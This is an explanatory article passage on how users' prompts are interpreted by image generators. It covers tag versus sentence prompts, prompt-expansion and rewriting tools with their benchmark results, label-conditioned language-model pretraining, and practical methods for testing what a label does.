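Part of the gap between what users intend and what the model produces comes from what users leave out. *DiffusionDB* (Wang, Montoya and colleagues, 2023) collected 1.8 million different prompts from Stable Diffusion's public chat server. Prompts were most often around 6 to 12 tokens long, which left nearly everything about the picture unspecified. The rest of the gap comes from words that mean something different in the training text than they do to the user, as "doctor" did in Illustrious. Adding detail helps with omissions, but not if the added words also have unexpected meanings.

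Nobody can calculate d, because the intended pictures exist only in the user's head. Researchers instead measure things such as whether the named objects appear or how attractive the picture looks. A method can do well on those measures and still produce pictures the user didn't want.

### Tags and sentences as instructions

The best argument for tags is that users can check what each one means. Someone who wants all the hair in two tails can look up "twintails", read the rule and search the archive for examples. Those examples are similar to the pictures that a model trained on the archive learned from. If the generated image is wrong, the user can remove one tag, generate again from the same starting noise and see what changes.

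No wiki page explains how a captioning model uses "pigtails". *Lens* (Microsoft Lens Team, 2026) describes an image generator trained on 800 million pictures, with captions written by GPT-4.1 that average 109 words. To find out what a word means in those captions, someone would have to compare a large sample of them with the pictures.

The list of tags is closed. Park and colleagues call Danbooru's vocabulary unsuitable for "interpolation tasks", which seems to mean asking for things that fall between existing tags. For example, there is no tag for hair in two tails with a single loose strand. A plain list of tags also can't show which of two girls has the sword.

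Sentences can do both, and users don't have to learn a new vocabulary. A good language-model encoder also adds knowledge from outside the captions. Lens was trained only on English captions, but it can follow prompts in several other languages, including Chinese and French, though less reliably.

In a sentence, a user can also mention something without asking for it. "The coach is as fierce as a tiger" describes a coach and no tiger, but "tiger" in a tag list would be a request for one. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight image generators on 698 prompts that mentioned something absent, imagined, part of a comparison or hidden from view. Given the coach prompt, one model put a tiger on the team's emblem and banner.

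The generators inappropriately drew the mentioned thing in 41% to 73% of pictures. The three commercial systems did so in at most 12% of pictures for simple negations such as "without", but every system failed at least 32% of the time in each of the other situations. These rates are higher than ordinary users would see, because the researchers kept most of the prompts only if Gemini had already failed on them. They also counted harmless additions such as the emblem. Even so, the results show that a sentence's grammar often has less effect than its nouns. Inside one generator, the researchers found almost as much attention on a mentioned object as on a requested one.

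If a model accepts both tags and sentences, it makes sense to use tags for traits with an exact definition and sentences for how things are arranged. Yeh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from tests with a later version of Illustrious, recommending a short description plus the most important tags. But when the original prompt was a list of tags, adding only more tags scored best. The scores measured attractiveness and visual flaws, so they don't show which form is better at giving the sword to the right girl.

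### Translating a request into tags

Software can help match a user's words to the training text. Prompt Squirrel, a free web tool for models trained on e621, checks a comma-separated prompt against a set of known tags. It highlights unknown tags, suggests corrections and recommends related tags.

To build the corrector, its developer treated each picture's tags as a short document and randomly replaced about 10% of them with aliases from the site. A language program trained on these documents gave each tag and its aliases similar vectors, which makes the aliases useful to people writing prompts too. The tool also compares each candidate with the rest of the prompt, based on which tags tend to appear together, and a slider controls how much that context counts.

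Prompt Squirrel leaves out tags that are too rare for reliable predictions, so an "unknown" tag may still have been in the image model's training data. Its recommendations also follow the usual patterns in the archive, as S2SRec2's do.

### Expanding a short prompt

TIPO keeps what the user typed without correcting it, adds tags, and then writes a longer description based on them. To build it, Yeh and colleagues trained a small language model on about 40 billion tokens of tags and captions, partly from Danbooru. For tags, they shuffled a picture's full list, kept the first few as a pretend user prompt, and had the model supply the rest. For captions, they always kept the first sentence and dropped some of the others.

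The table compares original prompts with versions expanded by TIPO and by GPT-4o-mini, a general language model. Kohaku XL Zeta generated the images for 32,768 lists of scenery tags, and SDXL generated those for 10,000 short captions.

| Prompts and measure | Original | TIPO | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags: distance from reference pictures (lower is better) | 0.356 | 0.228 | 0.541 |
| Tags: visual flaws (lower is better) | 0.574 | 0.081 | 0.251 |
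| Tags: attractiveness | 5.06 | 6.26 | 6.37 |
| Tags: variety | 16.8 | 13.3 | 8.7 |
| Captions: distance from reference pictures (lower is better) | 0.096 | 0.117 | 0.167 |
| Captions: visual flaws (lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.287 | 0.302 |
| Captions: attractiveness | 5.84 | 5.85 | 6.06 |
| Captions: variety | 38.2 | 37.1 | 34.7 |

TIPO helped a lot with tags but hardly at all with captions. The tag-trained model evidently needed longer tag lists like those in its training text, while SDXL could already handle a short caption. Measured variety fell in both cases, but random flaws also count as variety, so some of the drop for tags may be an improvement.

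Volunteers also preferred TIPO's pictures to those from the original prompts, by 80 votes to 28 excluding ties. Yeh and colleagues give TIPO's overall win rate as 62.8% in one place and 51.3% in another, so the direct count is easier to interpret. But because the volunteers hadn't written the prompts, they could judge whether a picture matched the words but not whether it was what the writer had in mind.

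### Rewriting rules and measured gains

Lens comes with a separate language model that rewrites prompts to resemble the long captions Lens was trained on. Under its general instructions, this rewriter should keep the user's objects, actions and setting, leave a detailed prompt nearly unchanged, and work out simple implications. For example, if the user wants a blackboard with the answer to 2+2, the new prompt should say that the blackboard shows "2+2=4".

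A separate set of instructions, for a test called OneIG that includes anime prompts, tells the rewriter to treat tags as "required visual constraints" and turn them into sentences, keeping exact counts and framing tags such as "cowboy shot". It also forbids guessing a character's identity from general traits. These rules preserve the tags' wording better than free rewriting would, but they can't guarantee that Lens gives the tags their Danbooru meanings. Lens learned "cowboy shot" from GPT-4.1's captions, so the phrase works as Danbooru users expect only to the extent that GPT-4.1 used it the same way.

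The Lens Team compared several rewriters on four tests:

| Rewriter | OneIG (mixed prompts) | GenEval (objects, counts, positions) | LongText (long passages of text) | CVTG (several pieces of text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.532 | 0.843 | 0.893 | 0.849 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.522 | 0.820 | 0.866 | 0.865 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.546 | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.883 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 0.559 | 0.874 | 0.924 | 0.888 |
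| GPT-5.5 | 0.557 | 0.930 | 0.937 | 0.869 |

The smallest rewriter made three of the four scores worse. The large GenEval gain with GPT-5.5 probably overstates the benefit to ordinary users, because the instructions were written for that test. They gave the rewriter the exact objects, counts and colors that the grader would check, and required well-separated objects that a detection program could easily find. The other tests also had their own instructions, so none of these scores measure how well the general instructions work.

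In another experiment, rewriting prompts helped more when they required some reasoning than when they only needed more detail. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade, 2026) used a 32-billion-parameter language model to rewrite prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The share of requirements met rose from 37.7% to 50.8% on the reasoning prompts and from 69.3% to 72.1% on the others. Rewriting also made each picture take 1.64 times as long.

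Given "a cherry tree in winter", one of the prompts that require reasoning, the image model drew spring blossoms because it associates them with cherry trees. The rewriter added the bare branches that winter implies, but it also added snow, which winter doesn't imply.

### Details nobody asked for

Expanding a prompt always adds details, and they can be quite specific. In one of Yeh and colleagues' examples, the user asks for a girl in a cozy café with a cup of coffee. TIPO adds long blonde hair, blue eyes, jewelry, a bracelet, a staircase behind her and the tag "teacup".

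The image model would have given the girl some hair color anyway, but without the expansion that color could vary from one picture to the next. Every picture made from the expanded text will tend to have a blonde girl until the user runs TIPO again or deletes the tag.

Lens's written rules say not to add important new elements, but the examples in its general instructions do. "A woman standing on a street" becomes a young woman with long dark hair in a beige trench coat, and "A family portrait" becomes a father, a mother, a teenage daughter and a young son. A language model shown these examples may well follow them instead of the rules, so a single parent with one child who asks for a family portrait could get the wrong family.

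A rewriter may also change something the user intended. *Maestro* (2025), which describes a system that repeatedly revises prompts, warns that a language model may treat a fantastical request as illogical and "fix" it. Hidden instructions can also add meaning the user didn't intend. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) examined image generators that place a standard system prompt before the user's words, and found that removing the system prompt weakened the gender associations in the encoded prompt.

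Unrequested detail can be useful when the user wants variety. In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, Peinl (2025) used language models to modify prompts for SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. The pictures became more diverse and less biased, though some elaborate prompts produced pictures that departed from what the user had asked for. A prompt rewriter can therefore reduce the gender skew in pictures of "a mechanic" or make it worse, depending on its instructions.

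*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) proposes that a rewriter should never do worse than leaving the prompt unchanged. This is a sensible goal, but the smallest rewriter for Lens shows that developers can't assume they have met it. A program can't always detect a failure either, because only the user knows whether they wanted the coat.

The simplest safeguard is to show users the expanded prompt and let them edit it. TIPO makes this easy by keeping the original words and adding the rest as separate tags and sentences. Abdulrahman and colleagues instead trained the text encoder to imitate the effect of a rewrite. This recovered 41% of the gain on reasoning prompts with almost no delay, but it produces no rewritten text to read, so a user who gets unwanted snow can't find the word that caused it.

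### Labels in language-model training

Language models can also learn from text that carries labels. The closest parallel to image tags is a model called CTRL, which Keskar, McCann and colleagues introduced in 2019. They put a control code at the start of each training text to indicate its source or type, such as a Wikipedia article, a horror story or a product review with a star rating. The model, with 1.63 billion parameters, learned to predict each word from the code and the words before it:

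p(text | code) = product over i of p(wordᵢ | earlier words, code)

After training, a user could give the same opening words with a different code and get a horror story instead of a review. Like alt text, many of these labels already existed for other purposes. Customers gave one-star ratings to inform other shoppers, but the model also learned from them what a complaint looks like.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues used labels to express a preference in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They scored training text for toxic language, personal information or badly formatted code, then marked each segment as good or bad. At generation time, they gave the model the marker for good text. This reduced unwanted output by up to a factor of ten while largely preserving the model's other abilities. Of the five methods they compared with ordinary training, labelling gave the best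 overall balance between these two goals, ahead of filtering out the bad text.

That result supports labeling poor examples instead of removing them, as developers do with quality tags. However, the experiments used small models, and each dealt with one clearly defined fault, such as toxicity, which is easier to score consistently than whether something is a "masterpiece".

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combines labels with other measures. The researchers filtered harmful web text, rewrote some of it in a safer context, added examples of refusals, and inserted a special marker into the harmful passages that remained. During generation, the system could avoid continuations the model associated with the marker, much as a negative prompt steers away from "blurry". Attacks succeeded 8.4% of the time, compared with 38.8% for a model trained without these measures. The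 8.4% figure reflects all the measures together, so it doesn't show how much the marker contributed.

A text label, like an image tag, comes to mean whatever its examples have in common, including the labeler's mistakes. If a toxicity classifier wrongly flags a dialect, the marker for good text will steer the model away from that dialect, just as score_9 can bring in plastic-looking shading. Text labels and image tags also both need enough examples of what the user wants to avoid.

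The comparison is weaker for how people give instructions. Danbooru's users wrote and debated thousands of definitions, whereas a developer chose the good and bad markers and a program applied them. A language model can also learn about a word from text that defines or discusses it, while an image network has to learn what the word refers to from pictures. Today's chat assistants learn to follow requests largely from later training on example conversations and feedback. These experiments are therefore better evidence about controlling a model's general behaviour than about how an assistant interprets a particular request.

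### Testing a label

Before relying on a label, a user should look for a written definition. For a Danbooru tag, this is the wiki page, ideally as it stood when the developer copied the archive. For a quality tag or a marker in a language model, it is the scoring rule, meaning who or what gave the scores and where the cut-offs were. A phrase in a sentence usually has no definition to check, so trials matter more.

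The next thing to check is how many training examples have the label. The site's current total may be too high if the model is older or its developer filtered out some of the pictures. Counts for combinations, such as the tag with "1boy", are just as important.

The user should then check what else appears with the label. One way is to use the ratio in Qu and Xie's PMI formula, which compares how often two labels appear together to how often they would by chance.

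Suppose 70% of the pictures tagged with a certain hat are also tagged with one character's name, but only 0.1% of the whole archive has that name. The name is 700 times as common among the hat pictures as in the archive, so a model prompted for the hat will probably draw the character too. Tag counts can't reveal traits that taggers leave out, such as lighting, so a random sample of the pictures is also worth looking through.

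Trials of the label alone need a comparison without it. Huang and colleagues replaced the word they were testing with a blank and counted how often the thing still appeared. A user can do the same by generating 50 pictures with the label and 50 without it. If the trait appears in 80% of the first set and 30% of the second, the label adds 50 percentage points. Treating the pictures as independent, the margin of error is about

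1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 0.17

or 17 points either way. That is precise enough to show that the label works, but not to compare two labels that differ slightly. It is also too few pictures for a safety control. A rating tag that never fails in 50 trials could still have a failure rate of nearly 6%.

A person who knows the definition should judge the results. Huang and colleagues found that common automatic scores, including CLIPScore, reward a picture for showing something the prompt only mentioned.

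Finally, the label needs testing in the kinds of prompts people will use, short and long, with different subjects and styles. Testing "score_8_up" on its own would have shown that it depended on the full string in Pony V6. In V7, "portrait" caused trouble when users combined it with a style tag. If five labels each work 90% of the time and don't affect one another, all five should be right in about 59% of pictures. A much lower figure means some of them interfere with each other, and removing one at a time will help show which.
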